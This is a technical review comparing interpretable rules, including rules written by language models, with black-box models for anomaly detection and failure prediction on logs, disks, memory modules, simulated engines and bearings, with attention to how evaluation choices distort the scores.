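Scoring each reading separately penalises a detector that finds every incident but marks only part of each. Point adjustment removes this penalty, but it can give a useless detector an excellent score. Suppose a trace of 3,000 readings contains one incident lasting 300 readings, and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. The program has a 95% chance of flagging at least one reading in the incident. If it does, point adjustment counts all 300 of the incident's readings as true positives, alongside about 27 false positives, for an F1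 score of about 0.96. Event-based scoring counts the incident as a single true positive, so with the same 27 false positives the F1 score is about 0.07.

*Argos* uses event-based scoring for its main results, so random alarms cannot explain them. However, this scoring gives full credit for detecting an incident at any point. In one real case, a model-training job on 256 graphics processors stopped making progress at 17:20, and engineers ended it at 17:50. An alarm at 17:49 would count as much as one at 17:21, although it would have saved almost no time.

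The rule that requires ten consecutive readings also shows how offline scoring can hide a detection delay. The generated code goes back and marks all ten readings as abnormal, but a live monitor cannot confirm the condition until the tenth reading arrives.

### Rules for logs and for stock levels

*CodeAD* applies the same approach to system logs. Its program groups the messages into windows of 20 and clusters similar windows. It then asks the language model for a rule that separates five normal windows from five abnormal ones. Because the windows are similar, the model has to look for the details that distinguish the two kinds. When the program supplied only one kind of window, the F1 score on the log of the Thunderbird supercomputer fell from 0.870 to 0.356.

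Other agents repair errors in the code and rewrite rules that are too specific, such as one that matches a particular network address. The program rejects any candidate rule that misclassifies even one validation window of the opposite kind. One accepted rule for Thunderbird raises an alarm if a window contains a certain network-driver error with the return code −254, or at least ten messages about refused connections or inappropriate device commands.

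*CodeAD* compares the resulting rules with other methods on three public logs. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rules used for the *CodeAD* scores. AdaptiveLog, the most accurate competitor overall, combines a small model with a large language model that it queries during monitoring.

| Log | Best neural network | AdaptiveLog | *CodeAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL supercomputer | 0.907 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
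| Hadoop cluster | 0.885 | 0.919 | 0.973 |
| Thunderbird supercomputer | 0.726 | 0.818 | 0.870 |

The rules are better at avoiding false alarms than at catching every anomaly. On Thunderbird, their precision was 0.993 and their recall 0.775, so they missed more than a fifth of the abnormal windows. This follows from the order in which the program applies them. It first runs the rules for normal windows and labels any window that matches one as normal. It then runs the rules for abnormal windows on the rest, and a window that matches nothing also counts as normal. An engineer who adds a rule for abnormal windows must therefore check that no rule for normal windows matches the same windows first.

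The choice of language model matters, but the most expensive model is not always the best. On Thunderbird, GPT-5 scored 0.821, less than the smaller GPT-5 mini, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.476 and one of the Qwen3 models scored 0.315. Writing the rules with GPT-5 mini cost about $4 per log, or seven cents per rule, which implies nearly 60 rules per log. Each rule is short, but an engineer would have to read them all to know everything that could raise or suppress an alarm.

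Language models can also supply the labels. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find products with unusual stock problems. Several language models label charts of weekly stock data, and the system keeps a label only if all the models agree. Human experts review samples and refine the instructions. A language model then writes rules and revises them based on their errors. One rule flags a product if its value has risen more than tenfold in a week and is now at least 50.

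On 10,000 products, the rules had an F1 score of 0.920, compared with 0.819 for Amazon's existing method, which was designed for whole product categories. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.960 when judging the charts directly, but took about five hours, while the rules took four seconds. The test labels came from the same language models, with human review, so methods that imitate those models have an advantage. Requiring agreement may also have removed many of the hardest cases. The comparison is good evidence that rules can reproduce a language model's judgements quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that those judgements are right.

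### Detectors written by newer models

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) removed the need for labelled failures by inserting artificial anomalies into normal data, such as a sensor that freezes or a cycle with the wrong period. A language model then edits a short numerical program about 100 times in an hour to improve the program's score on these anomalies, keeping a record of every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best programs, one detector for single signals and another for several signals together.

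Berghaus tested the detectors on 16 groups of real and synthetic data. When each reading was scored separately, without point adjustment, the Opus detectors had the highest F1 score on nine groups. Time-RCD, a large neural network trained in advance to detect anomalies in many kinds of data, had the highest on two. Both averaged about 0.46 over the 11 groups with single signals, but on the Yahoo data the neural network scored 0.89 and the Opus detectors 0.52. The detectors therefore matched a strong black box overall, but could still be much less accurate on a particular kind of signal.

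The result also depended on which language model wrote the program. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra produced a slightly better detector for several signals on this benchmark, but a much worse one for single signals. Berghaus ran each search only once per setting, so some of this difference may be luck. A detector may also miss any kind of fault that does not resemble the artificial anomalies.

The programs are short, but they are not rules in the sense of short logical formulas. The detector for single signals divides each window into slow and fast rhythms and calculates 19 numbers, including how evenly the signal's energy is spread across those rhythms. It then measures how far these numbers, taken together, are from those of normal windows. This distance depends on how the 19 numbers normally vary together, which requires 190 fitted values for each window length. An engineer can read the code and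 understand the method, but cannot check an alarm by hand, as they could with a rule like "air flow > 9.58".

The search may still help people who want shorter rules. When Berghaus kept the distance measure but replaced the 19 numbers with a standard set of features, the average F1 score for single signals fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so most of the advantage came from the language model's choice of what to calculate. A language model could propose quantities to calculate from raw signals, and a rule learner could then look for a simple limit on one or two of them. Berghaus did not test how much accuracy this would preserve.

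## Accuracy on disks, memory and logs

Data centres keep failure records for hundreds of thousands of components, so they are good places to measure how much accuracy an operator loses by using a short rule. On disks, a simple warning flag picks out nearly as many high-risk drives as a large tree ensemble, but it is much worse at telling which of them will fail. On memory modules, an ensemble caught far more failures than an expert's rule. On system logs, recent rules have matched or beaten neural networks. Much of the difference on disks and memory comes from the measurements each predictor receives, and less from whether the predictor is interpretable.

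### A warning flag for disks

Amer and Long fitted their lifetime models to the records of 504,624 Backblaze drives, of which 31,881 failed. They also gave each drive a warning flag based on Backblaze's five-counter rule. A drive counts as warned from the first day on which any of the five counters has a raw value other than zero:

- reallocated sectors (SMART 5)
- reported uncorrectable errors (187)
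- command timeouts (188)
- sectors awaiting reallocation (197)
- offline uncorrectable sectors (198)

A drive keeps its "warned" status even if the counter later returns to zero. Before the warning, it is "clear", but many drives do not report all five counters, so "clear" means only that the records contain no warning. Seagate drives make up 99% of those that ever had a non-zero value for counter 187 or 188, so for most other drives the warning depends on the remaining three counters.

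The flag on its own is a very short rule. Amer and Long did not score it as a predictor, but it can be scored from their counts. They took every drive in service on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025 and checked whether it failed within 365 days. A drive in service on several of these dates counts once for each, which gives 1,487,544 cases and 20,552 failures. The drive already had a warning on 1 January in 103,347 cases, and 8,661 of these ended in failure within the 365 days.

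The bare rule therefore has a recall of 42%, a false alarm rate of 6.5% and a precision of 8.4%, which means that about 11 warned drives survived the year for each one that failed. The recall is much lower than the 76% of failures that had a warning by the day of failure, because many warnings first appear during the year. An operator who checks the counters daily would see those too, though sometimes only shortly before the failure.

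### The flag against boosted trees

Amer and Long added the flag to a statistical lifetime model. The model's failure rate depends on a drive's age through two Weibull curves, which are standard curves for rates that rise or fall with age. One suits early failures and the other suits wear. The model multiplies this rate by a factor m for the drive model and, if the drive has a warning, by a factor w for its manufacturer. Leaving aside an adjustment for uncertainty about m, the chance of failure within a given period is

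p = 1 − exp(−m × w × H),

where H is the age-related failure rate added up over the period. If m × H is 0.01, a clear drive has a 1% chance of failing, and a warned drive with w = 10 has a 9.5% chance. Amer and Long estimated w from earlier years. For the 2018 forecast it was 4.5 for Seagate drives and 34 for drives made by HGST. They then rescaled all the rates by one constant so that the warnings would shift risk between drives without adding much to the total.

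An engineer could calculate this forecast by hand from a table of factors. However, it comes from a flag inside a statistical model rather than from a rule alone, so its scores show what a simple, readable predictor can achieve but don't isolate the performance of a logical formula.

The black box in the comparison is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees with 36 inputs. The inputs include each error count, its change over the last one and three months, temperature, usage, age and drive model. The one-year ensembles had up to 152 trees with up to 63 leaves each, and the 90-day ensembles had up to 427 trees. For each forecast date, Amer and Long trained the ensemble only on periods that had already ended. They also trained a version that received the warning flag but not the rest of the SMART record.

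The table compares the forecasts. Log loss measures the quality of the probabilities. If a drive's forecast probability of failure is p, the drive adds −ln(p) to the loss if it fails and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A failure therefore adds 2.3 if its forecast probability was 10% and 0.9 if it was 40%. The reductions in the table are relative to the lifetime model without warnings.

| Predictor | Period | AUC | Failures among the riskiest tenth of drives | Reduction in log loss | Predicted / actual failures |
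|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime model | 1 year | 0.643 | 19% | – | 1.05 |
| Lifetime model and warning | 1 year | 0.735 | 44% | 8,615 (8%) | 1.03 |
| Trees with warning only | 1 year | 0.719 | 44% | 8,220 (8%) | 1.15 |
| Trees with full SMART record | 1 year | 0.744 | 47% | 14,664 (14%) | 1.19 |
| Lifetime model | 90 days | 0.663 | 23% | – | 1.13 |
| Lifetime model and warning | 90 days | 0.799 | 61% | 4,213 (11%) | 1.12 |
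| Trees with warning only | 90 days | 0.816 | 62% | 5,185 (14%) | 1.23 |
| Trees with full SMART record | 90 days | 0.828 | 64% | 8,862 (24%) | 1.22 |

If an operator only wants a list of the riskiest tenth of its drives for the coming year, the simpler forecaster is almost as good as the trees. The trees' list includes three percentage points more of the failures, or roughly 500 more of the 20,552 failures over eight years. The flag alone would do about as well as the simpler forecaster. It covers 6.9% of the drives, and if randomly chosen unflagged drives filled the rest of the tenth, the list would include about 44% of the failures.

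The lifetime model helps more with ranking the whole fleet. A yes-or-no rule has an AUC of (1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2, which is about 0.68 for the flag alone. The lifetime model, which also uses age and drive model, has an AUC of 0.735.

The trees' larger reduction in log loss reflects an advantage that barely shows in the overall AUC. Amer and Long examined the one-year forecasts separately for warned and clear drives, excluding drives that staff retired during the year. Among warned drives, the full trees had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the lifetime model with the warning. Among clear drives, the AUCs were 0.61 for the trees and 0.62 for the lifetime model. The difference among warned drives has little effect on the overall AUC because fewer than 4% of the pairs it compares consist of two warned drives.

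The trees would greatly help an operator decide which warned drives to replace. Only one in 12 of the drives flagged will fail within the year, and the flag does not indicate which one. The trees are much better at identifying it. More than half of all failures come without an earlier warning, and neither method predicts these much better than chance.

### Why the trees do better

The trees' advantage comes mainly from the extra measurements. With only the flag, they did slightly worse than the lifetime model over one year, with an AUC of 0.719 against 0.735. They did better at 90 days, but they also had one more input, which was whether the warning was present in the latest monthly record. Adding the full record increased their reduction in log loss by more than two thirds in both periods.

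A readable model could use some of this extra information. For example, the trees relied quite heavily on how much the counts of reallocated sectors and uncorrectable errors rose over the last month, particularly for the 90-day forecasts. A temporal formula can express such a rise. The flag can't, because it treats a drive with one old error like a drive with hundreds of new ones. Amer and Long did not test a learned rule on these inputs, so their results do not show how much of the gap one would close.

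Amer and Long tested one step in that direction. A warned drive fails at a rate of 86% a year during the first 30 days after its first warning, but at only 5.7% a year once it has had the warning for two years. The worst drives fail early and leave the group, so the drop does not mean that damaged drives heal. Amer and Long built a model in which a drive can move from clear to warned, and from either state to failure or retirement, at rates that depend on the time since the warning. The model reduced log loss by 9,994 over one year and 5,333 over 90 days, recovering about a quarter of the trees' extra reduction in each case. The one-year improvement over the simpler forecaster is small compared with the variation between years. An engineer could easily turn the same pattern into a rule that treats new warnings as more urgent than old ones.

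In a typical year, the simpler forecaster and the full trees were both wrong by a factor of about 1.4, so neither would be a safe basis for deciding how many spare drives to buy. The totals in the last column of the table show that the simpler forecaster predicted 3% too many failures over one year and the full trees 19% too many, but the 3% comes from large errors that cancelled out. For 2020, both methods predicted more than twice as many failures as occurred. For 2022 and 2023, the lifetime model without the warning, whose totals are similar, predicted about 30% too few.

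The study may make the simple flag look better than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. Backblaze's staff use the same counters to decide which drives to remove, so the flag might be less accurate for an operator that waits for drives to stop working. Amer and Long also used the test years while developing their models, so the scores do not come from entirely unseen data.

### Learned formulas and trees on disks

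Brunello and colleagues tested their learned formulas on one Seagate drive model. They trained on records from October and November 2016, with 11,423 healthy and 148 failing drives, and tested on December 2016. They ran the genetic search ten times and compared the average with published results for the same data. The drive counts in the table follow from the precision and recall on the 86 failing test drives.

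| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's master's thesis, 2017 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 46 | 45 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2020 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 35 | 5 |
| Learned STL formulas, 2025 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 40 | 6 |

The learned formulas have the best F1 score, and their false alarms are rare enough for a technician to act on each one. But they caught only five more failures than the 2020 method, and with 86 failing drives, that difference could easily be due to chance. The F1 score ranged from 0.58 to 0.64 over the ten runs, but this range reflects only the randomness of the search, since every run used the same test drives. The group's 2024 version averaged 0.60, so the later changes to the algorithm made little difference on disks.

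The comparison also lacks a strong current baseline. Brunello and colleagues took the older predictors' scores from earlier publications and did not train a boosted-tree model on the same records. Their result shows that readable formulas can match older disk predictors, but not how much accuracy an operator would lose by using them instead of the best available ensemble.

The choice of data matters more than any difference in the table. Earlier work had reached an F1 score of 0.93 on a larger and easier selection of drives, compared with 0.56 on the selection Brunello and colleagues used. They left out the larger selection for lack of time. A rule that scored 0.9 on the easier drives could therefore be worse than one that scored 0.6 on the harder ones.

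The same problem appears in an earlier study from 2021, in which Amram and colleagues trained an optimal decision tree to predict failures within 30 days, again for a single drive model. They used one year of records and kept each drive entirely in either the training or the test set. The tree had an AUC of 0.724, caught 55% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 12%. They wrote that such trees perform about as well as black boxes, but based this on earlier work with other data and did not test a black box on the disk data.

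The tree's false alarm rate of 12% would be too high to justify replacing every drive it flags. Backblaze's fleet had an average failure rate of 1.71% a year, or about 0.14% in 30 days. At that rate, about 140 of 100,000 drives would fail in 30 days, and the tree would catch about 77 of them while raising nearly 12,000 false alarms. The published accuracy of 86.1% doesn't show this problem, partly because failures must have been much more common in the test data. Given the tree's recall and false alarm rate, about 6% of the test records must have come from drives about to fail to produce that accuracy.

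The tree's cut-off was also low, since it raised an alarm at any estimated risk above 5%. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and caught fewer failures. Brunello and colleagues' formulas had a false alarm rate of about 0.03%, but they classified each drive once over a whole month, while the tree classified each daily record. The two rates therefore do not show which method is better.

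### An expert rule for memory modules

A readable rule did much worse than a black box on memory modules. The rule, from a 2022 study by researchers including Intel engineers, uses the position of wrong bits within a piece of data. In the relevant modules, each chip sends its data through four pins in eight successive steps, so an error in one chip can affect any of 32 positions. The server's error correction can repair some patterns of wrong bits more reliably than others. One published scheme can always repair an error if all the wrong bits lie within a certain half of the 32 positions. Patterns that the error correction may not be able to repair are called risky.

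The rule is based on the idea that a risky error pattern the server has corrected may soon grow into one it cannot correct. In its simplest form, the rule raises an alarm when a module has had at least one corrected error with a risky pattern in the last 24 hours. An engineer can read this condition and explain it from the hardware's design.

Yu and colleagues compared the rule with three black-box models on Intel's Purley server platform, using records from Huawei's data centres. The models included LightGBM, which trains gradient-boosted trees, and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables of data.

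| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Interruptions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 37% |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 52% |
| FT-Transformer | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 58% |
| LightGBM | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 65% |

The last column applies Yu and colleagues' formula for interruptions to virtual machines, again assuming that one tenth of the moved machines suffer one:

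- expert rule: (1 − 0.1 / 0.53) × 0.46 = 0.37
- LightGBM: (1 − 0.1 / 0.54) × 0.80 = 0.65

Suppose that 1,000 servers would crash without any prediction. The rule misses 540 of these crashes and raises 868 alarms, 460 of them correct. Responding to the alarms causes as many interruptions as about 87 crashes, so total interruptions fall from the equivalent of 1,000 crashes to 627. LightGBM misses only 200 crashes but raises 1,481 alarms. Responding to them causes as many interruptions as 148 crashes, for a total of 348.

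The two predictors have almost the same precision, so the difference comes from recall. LightGBM would remain ahead even if moving the machines caused several times as many interruptions. If moving interrupted more than about 54% of the machines, neither predictor would be worth using.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field* (2024) argues that precision, recall and similar scores are not enough to judge failure predictors for supercomputers. It recommends adding a cost–benefit analysis that compares the computing time saved with the resources spent on training, prediction and prevention. Yu and colleagues' formula applies the same idea to cloud customers, but it does not count model training or the replacement of healthy modules.

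The table leaves out sudden failures, which have no earlier logged error. Counting them as missed would lower LightGBM's recall on Purley to about 58% and the rule's to about 34%.

The rule also had no version for the study's two other platforms, a newer Intel platform and one of Huawei's own. Their error correction works differently, so experts would have to identify the risky patterns for each. Yu and colleagues could train the black boxes on all three platforms, but the best F1 scores were lower on these two, at 0.50 on the newer Intel platform and 0.54 on Huawei's. A program that learns readable rules from data could be retrained in the same way, so this disadvantage comes from writing the rules by hand, not from making them readable.

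### Whether readability caused the loss

In the comparison on memory modules, the expert rule is more readable than LightGBM, but the two also differ in other ways. The rule was written by hand and uses a single kind of information, while LightGBM learned from many features. An earlier study helps to separate the effects of these differences. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction*, trained LightGBM on nine months of records from servers with Intel processors and tested it on the next three months. They then retrained it with groups of features removed.

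| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Expert rule and a fault in a memory column | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Expert rule and a fault in a memory bank | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| LightGBM without error positions or risky patterns | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM without risky patterns | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LightGBM with all features | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

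LightGBM did worse than the expert rule when it had no information about the positions of wrong bits. An operator with only ordinary error counts and module specifications would therefore do better to obtain the bit positions and apply one readable condition than to train a large ensemble on the existing data. With the positions but without the experts' list of risky patterns, LightGBM outperformed the rule, so it could learn much of what the experts knew. Adding the patterns improved it further.

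The rule might also have scored higher in its original version, which has different patterns for different manufacturers and part numbers. Those details were never published, so Yu and colleagues had to apply the same patterns to every module. The rule's precision, recall and F1 score are identical in the 2023 and 2024 studies, although the studies describe data from different years, so the later figures may come from the earlier study.

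In the table, adding a second condition to the expert rule with "and" made its alarms more reliable, but the rule then missed about nine in ten failures. The 2023 study found the same effect on its training data with counts of risky errors and patterns. Requiring more than two of each within 24 hours raised precision from 52% to 86%, and a third condition raised it to 89%. To approach LightGBM's recall, a readable rule would need several conditions joined with "or", each catching a different kind of failure.

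The pools of formulas that Brunello and colleagues learn for disks have this structure. Neither memory study trained such a pool, or even a small decision tree, on the features that LightGBM received. The difference of 0.15 in F1 score is therefore the loss from using one particular expert rule. Requiring a readable model could lower F1 by much less, but nobody can calculate the amount from these experiments.

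The advantage may also depend on how early the warning has to come. LightGBM's F1 score of 0.64 in the 2023 study counts any alarm at least one second before the failure. The table below shows its results when alarms had to come earlier.

| Minimum lead time | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Interruptions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 67% |
| 15 minutes | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 59% |
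| 1 hour | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 33% |

Fifteen minutes can be enough to move virtual machines to another server, but the move may take up to an hour under a heavy workload. Yu and colleagues did not report the rule's results for these longer lead times. The rule might lose accuracy as quickly as LightGBM does, or more slowly, so it is unclear how large LightGBM's advantage is for operators who need an hour's notice.

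### Rules and neural networks on logs

Unlike disk and memory records, system logs contain messages that programmers write for people to read. The simplest detectors search these messages for words such as "failure" or "exception". *Improving Log-Based Anomaly Detection Through Learned Adaptive Filter* (Xiong and Cai, 2025) describes three generations of methods. The first used handwritten keyword rules. The second used classical machine learning, such as logistic regression and decision trees, with features that people designed. The third uses neural networks, which learn features from the sequence of messages.

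Xiong and Cai write that neural networks can outperform the classical methods because they extract features automatically and can model more complex relationships. They object to keyword rules mainly because the rules take a lot of work to write and do not transfer well to new systems, which is an argument about labour more than accuracy.

DeepLog, a widely used neural detector, shows why such comparisons are difficult. It learns from normal logs to predict the type of the next message, and it flags a sequence as abnormal when the actual message is not one of the k types it ranked most likely. Raising k reduces false alarms but causes DeepLog to miss more anomalies.

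Small changes in k can have large effects because each sequence contains many messages. Suppose that in normal operation the next message is among the top k with probability q, independently each time. If one unexpected message is enough for an alarm, a normal sequence with n predictions causes a false alarm with probability

1 − qⁿ.

With 20 predictions, this is about 18% for q = 0.99 but only 2% for q = 0.999. Slightly increasing k could therefore remove most of the false alarms, but would also let through some abnormal messages.

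Xiong and Cai tested different values of k for DeepLog and a similar detector, LogAnomaly, on HDFS, a public log from a distributed file system. The F1 scores fell sharply when k was too small or too large. Researchers usually regard a difference of 0.01 in F1 score as significant, so whether a neural network appears to beat a simpler method can depend on the choice of k. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose k on separate data and tune the simpler method's settings just as carefully.

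Xiong and Cai trained a second model to choose k for each sequence, using reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and error. This gave better results than fixed values of k on HDFS and on the BGL supercomputer log. However, it makes an alarm even harder to explain, because an engineer would have to understand both why the network rated a message as unlikely and why the second model chose that value of k.

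The need to tune k also weakens one of the main arguments for these detectors, that they can learn without labelled anomalies. An operator needs labels to calculate an F1 score. An operator with enough labelled anomalies to choose k well could also use them to train a decision tree or learn a rule.

Rule learning from labelled logs has become much more competitive now that language models can write the rules. The *CodeAD* rules, for example, had higher F1 scores than the best neural network on all three logs. These scores show that detecting anomalies in large logs does not require a neural network, although they do not show that rules are better for every kind of anomaly.

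Accuracy probably depends heavily on the kind of anomaly. If a fault produces a message that never appears in normal operation, a rule with one condition can detect it. If every message is normal but the order is wrong, keyword rules and simple counts of message types will miss the fault, while a network that predicts the next message may detect it. A temporal formula can also describe the correct order, for example by requiring every "file opened" message to be followed by "file closed". Such a formula is readable if the system has only a few important sequences, but a large system may have thousands.

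## Accuracy on plants, engines and machines

Few factories have failure records as large as a data centre's, because maintenance crews try to repair machines before they break. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulators and on test rigs with deliberately damaged parts. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, report that real operating data make up only about 24% of the data in recent work on their subject. Rules have scored well on simulated and test-rig data, but several of the tests are too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy, and few compare the rules with a strong black-box model.

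### Simulated plants and engines

Brunello and colleagues tested their learned formulas on 1,000 runs of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, each lasting 48 hours and half of them with a fault. The formulas had a precision and recall of 1.00, as did the group's 2024 version and two older methods, one using image processing and the other a support vector machine. Because all four methods scored perfectly, the test cannot show whether using rules reduces accuracy. Detection speed might distinguish the methods, but Brunello and colleagues give no detection times for the older two.

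The perfect score also came from a large pool of formulas. The program made two passes over 500 failing runs and could add one formula per run in each pass, up to 1,000 in total. Detection became perfect early, so a much smaller pool might have detected failures equally well.

On the C-MAPSS jet engines, the scores do differ. The simulation does not record when an engine became unhealthy, so Brunello and colleagues followed Kim and Sohn, who published a neural network for the same task in 2020, and derived the label from the engine's age. Each of the 100 training engines supplied two traces. The first 70% of its life served as a healthy trace, and its whole life served as a failing one. The 100 test traces stop some time before the engine fails. A test engine counts as unhealthy if

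readings so far ≥ 0.7 × (readings so far + readings left).

By this definition, 39 test engines were unhealthy and 61 were healthy. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall, assuming that Kim and Sohn used the same test engines.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Unhealthy engines caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sohn's neural network, 2020 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 39 | 16 |
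| Learned STL formulas, 2024 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 25 | 1 |
| Learned STL formulas, 2025 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 34 | 3 |

The 2025 formulas have the highest F1 score and a false alarm rate of 5%. Compared with the neural network, they raise 13 fewer false alarms but miss five or six more unhealthy engines. They are therefore cheaper only if a miss costs less than about 2.4 times as much as a false alarm, and a miss on an aircraft engine could cost far more. However, a miss in this test would not necessarily lead to a failure, because the engine still has some life left when the test trace stops and continued monitoring could catch the problem later.

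The number of false alarms also depends on the assumed end of healthy life. The training engines in this part of the dataset run for 206 cycles on average, so the 70% rule treats a typical engine as healthy for its first 144 cycles. Hakyemez and Gökhan follow another common convention, which puts the start of decline 125 cycles before failure, or after about 81 cycles. An alarm at cycle 120 is false under the first convention and reasonable under the second, so some of the neural network's 16 false alarms may have been early detections. (The simulator produces one reading per operating cycle, so the lead times that Brunello and colleagues give in seconds are better understood as numbers of cycles.)

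The baseline is also old, because Brunello and colleagues copied the network's score from the 2020 publication and did not train a newer model on the same traces. Hakyemez and Gökhan trained five kinds of black-box model on C-MAPSS to predict an engine's remaining life rather than a yes-or-no label. The table shows R², the share of the variation in remaining life that the predictions explain.

| Model | Engines with one operating condition and one fault type | Engines with six operating conditions and two fault types | Backblaze disks |
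|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.301 |
| Simple neural network | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.296 |
| LSTM, a network with a memory | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.252 |
| Transformer | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.235 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.855 | 0.866 | 0.276 |

On the engines that Brunello and colleagues used (the first column of scores), the boosted trees' typical error was about 12 cycles. For an average engine, the boundary between healthy and unhealthy lies about 62 cycles before failure, so converting these predictions into the yes-or-no label would probably produce errors mainly on engines near the boundary. Hakyemez and Gökhan did not try this and tested no rules, so it is unclear whether boosted trees would beat the formulas' 0.89, but they would at least be a stronger baseline than a single network from 2020.

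The last column gives a reason to be cautious about simulated data in general. Hakyemez and Gökhan trained the same kinds of model on records from 2,444 drives to predict how many days remained before a disk failed, and the best model explained only about 30% of the variation. A high score on simulated engines is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on real equipment, whether the predictor is a rule or a black box.

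### How a temporal logic neural network works

Bearings are a harder test for rules, because a vibration sensor takes thousands of readings a second and no single reading means much. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network*, approached the problem with a network whose neurons correspond to the parts of an STL formula. A signal passes through it in four steps:

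1. A neuron compares every value in the signal with a threshold c and calculates the margin, which is x − c for the condition "x ≥ c".
2. A small encoder chooses an interval, and the next neuron applies "always", "eventually" or a combination of the two to the margins in that interval.
3. One neuron joins the resulting conditions with "and", and another joins them with "or". Each condition has a weight.
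4. The output neuron joins these two results with "and". A positive output means that the signal matches the formula.

Gradient descent adjusts the thresholds, intervals and weights by calculating how a small change in each would affect the error. Ordinary STL robustness makes this difficult, because the minimum of ten margins depends on only one of them and gives the program no reason to improve the other nine. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the minimum with a kind of average. For N conditions with margins ρᵢ and weights wᵢ, the value of "and" is

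((1 + w₁ρ₁) × … × (1 + w_N ρ_N))^(1/N) − 1

if all the margins are positive. Otherwise, it is the sum of the negative wᵢρᵢ divided by N. With weights of 1 and margins of 0.2 and 0.5, the result is about 0.34, and raising either margin increases it. With margins of −0.2 and 0.5, the result is −0.1. It is negative whenever any condition fails, so the network's answer agrees with the truth of the formula.

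Training starts with a single temporal neuron. If the error remains too high, the program adds another neuron of a randomly chosen type. It also removes connections whose weights are too small. After training, an engineer can read the operators, intervals and thresholds directly from the network.

Chen and colleagues used 880 vibration samples of 1,024 readings each, from bearings in four conditions: normal, or with a pit in the inner ring, the outer ring or a rolling element. They learned a separate formula of two or three clauses for each condition. On test sets of 200 samples, the formulas for normal bearings and inner-ring faults made no errors, and the other two each misclassified nine samples (4.5%).

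However, Chen and colleagues did not apply these formulas to the raw vibration. They first split each signal into frequency bands, calculated a measure of energy for each band, and shortened the result to 128 values. A clause such as "always below 0.3 from point 14 to point 31" therefore describes how energy is spread over frequencies, even though it looks like a statement about time. The experiment shows that short formulas can classify bearings after an expert has chosen a suitable transformation. It compared them only with other methods for learning logical formulas, so it does not measure any loss of accuracy against black-box models.

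### Rules on raw vibration

A later network starts much closer to the raw signal. Tian, Cui and Chen (2024), in *A Neural-Symbolic Network for Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings*, added a first layer that slides 16 wavelets (short oscillating patterns) along the signal and records how well each one matches at every point. Training adjusts the wavelets together with the formulas.

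Tian and colleagues tested the network on two public datasets (Case Western Reserve University and MFPT) and on noisier recordings from their own university.

| Data | Input | Accuracy of the logic network | Accuracy of the best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | vibration signal | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| MFPT | vibration signal | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Own recordings | vibration signal | 85.6% | not tested |
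| Own recordings | power spectrum | 100.0% | not tested |

On the public data, the logic network's loss of accuracy was small in percentage points, at 2.3 and 1.0, but larger when measured in errors. It misclassified about one Case Western sample in 44, while the best neural network misclassified none. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not yet match other deep learning models in accuracy or efficiency.

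Tian and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on raw signals from their own recordings to noise and shifting peaks. A damaged bearing produces a series of impacts, and their position within a sample depends on when the sample starts. A power spectrum shows how much energy the signal has at each frequency and is largely unaffected by when the impacts happen. With power spectra as input, a single condition described an outer-ring fault: normalised power of at least 0.34 everywhere from about 1,667 to 1,745 Hz. No ordinary neural network was given the same test, so some of the difficulty may come from the recordings and not from the logic.

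The accuracy figures are also for the whole network, which passes its formulas to a final classifier. The printed formulas could not classify faults on their own. For the power spectra, the normal formula requires a power of at least 0.4028 at every frequency from 732 to 841 Hz, while the formula for an inner-ring fault requires at least 0.0006 at any one frequency from 795 to 904 Hz. Because these ranges overlap, every spectrum that matches the normal formula also matches the fault formula. The network must rely on the weights, which the printed formulas omit, and the final classifier to tell the two apart. In the formulas for raw vibration, a condition on "feature 13" also means little to an engineer who does not know what the thirteenth wavelet detects.

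Even the neural networks' near-perfect scores on this kind of data are doubtful. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) examines leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data. On the Case Western data, a neural network called WDCNN scored 99.96% when the same physical bearings appeared in training and testing under different conditions, but only 64.34% without this overlap.

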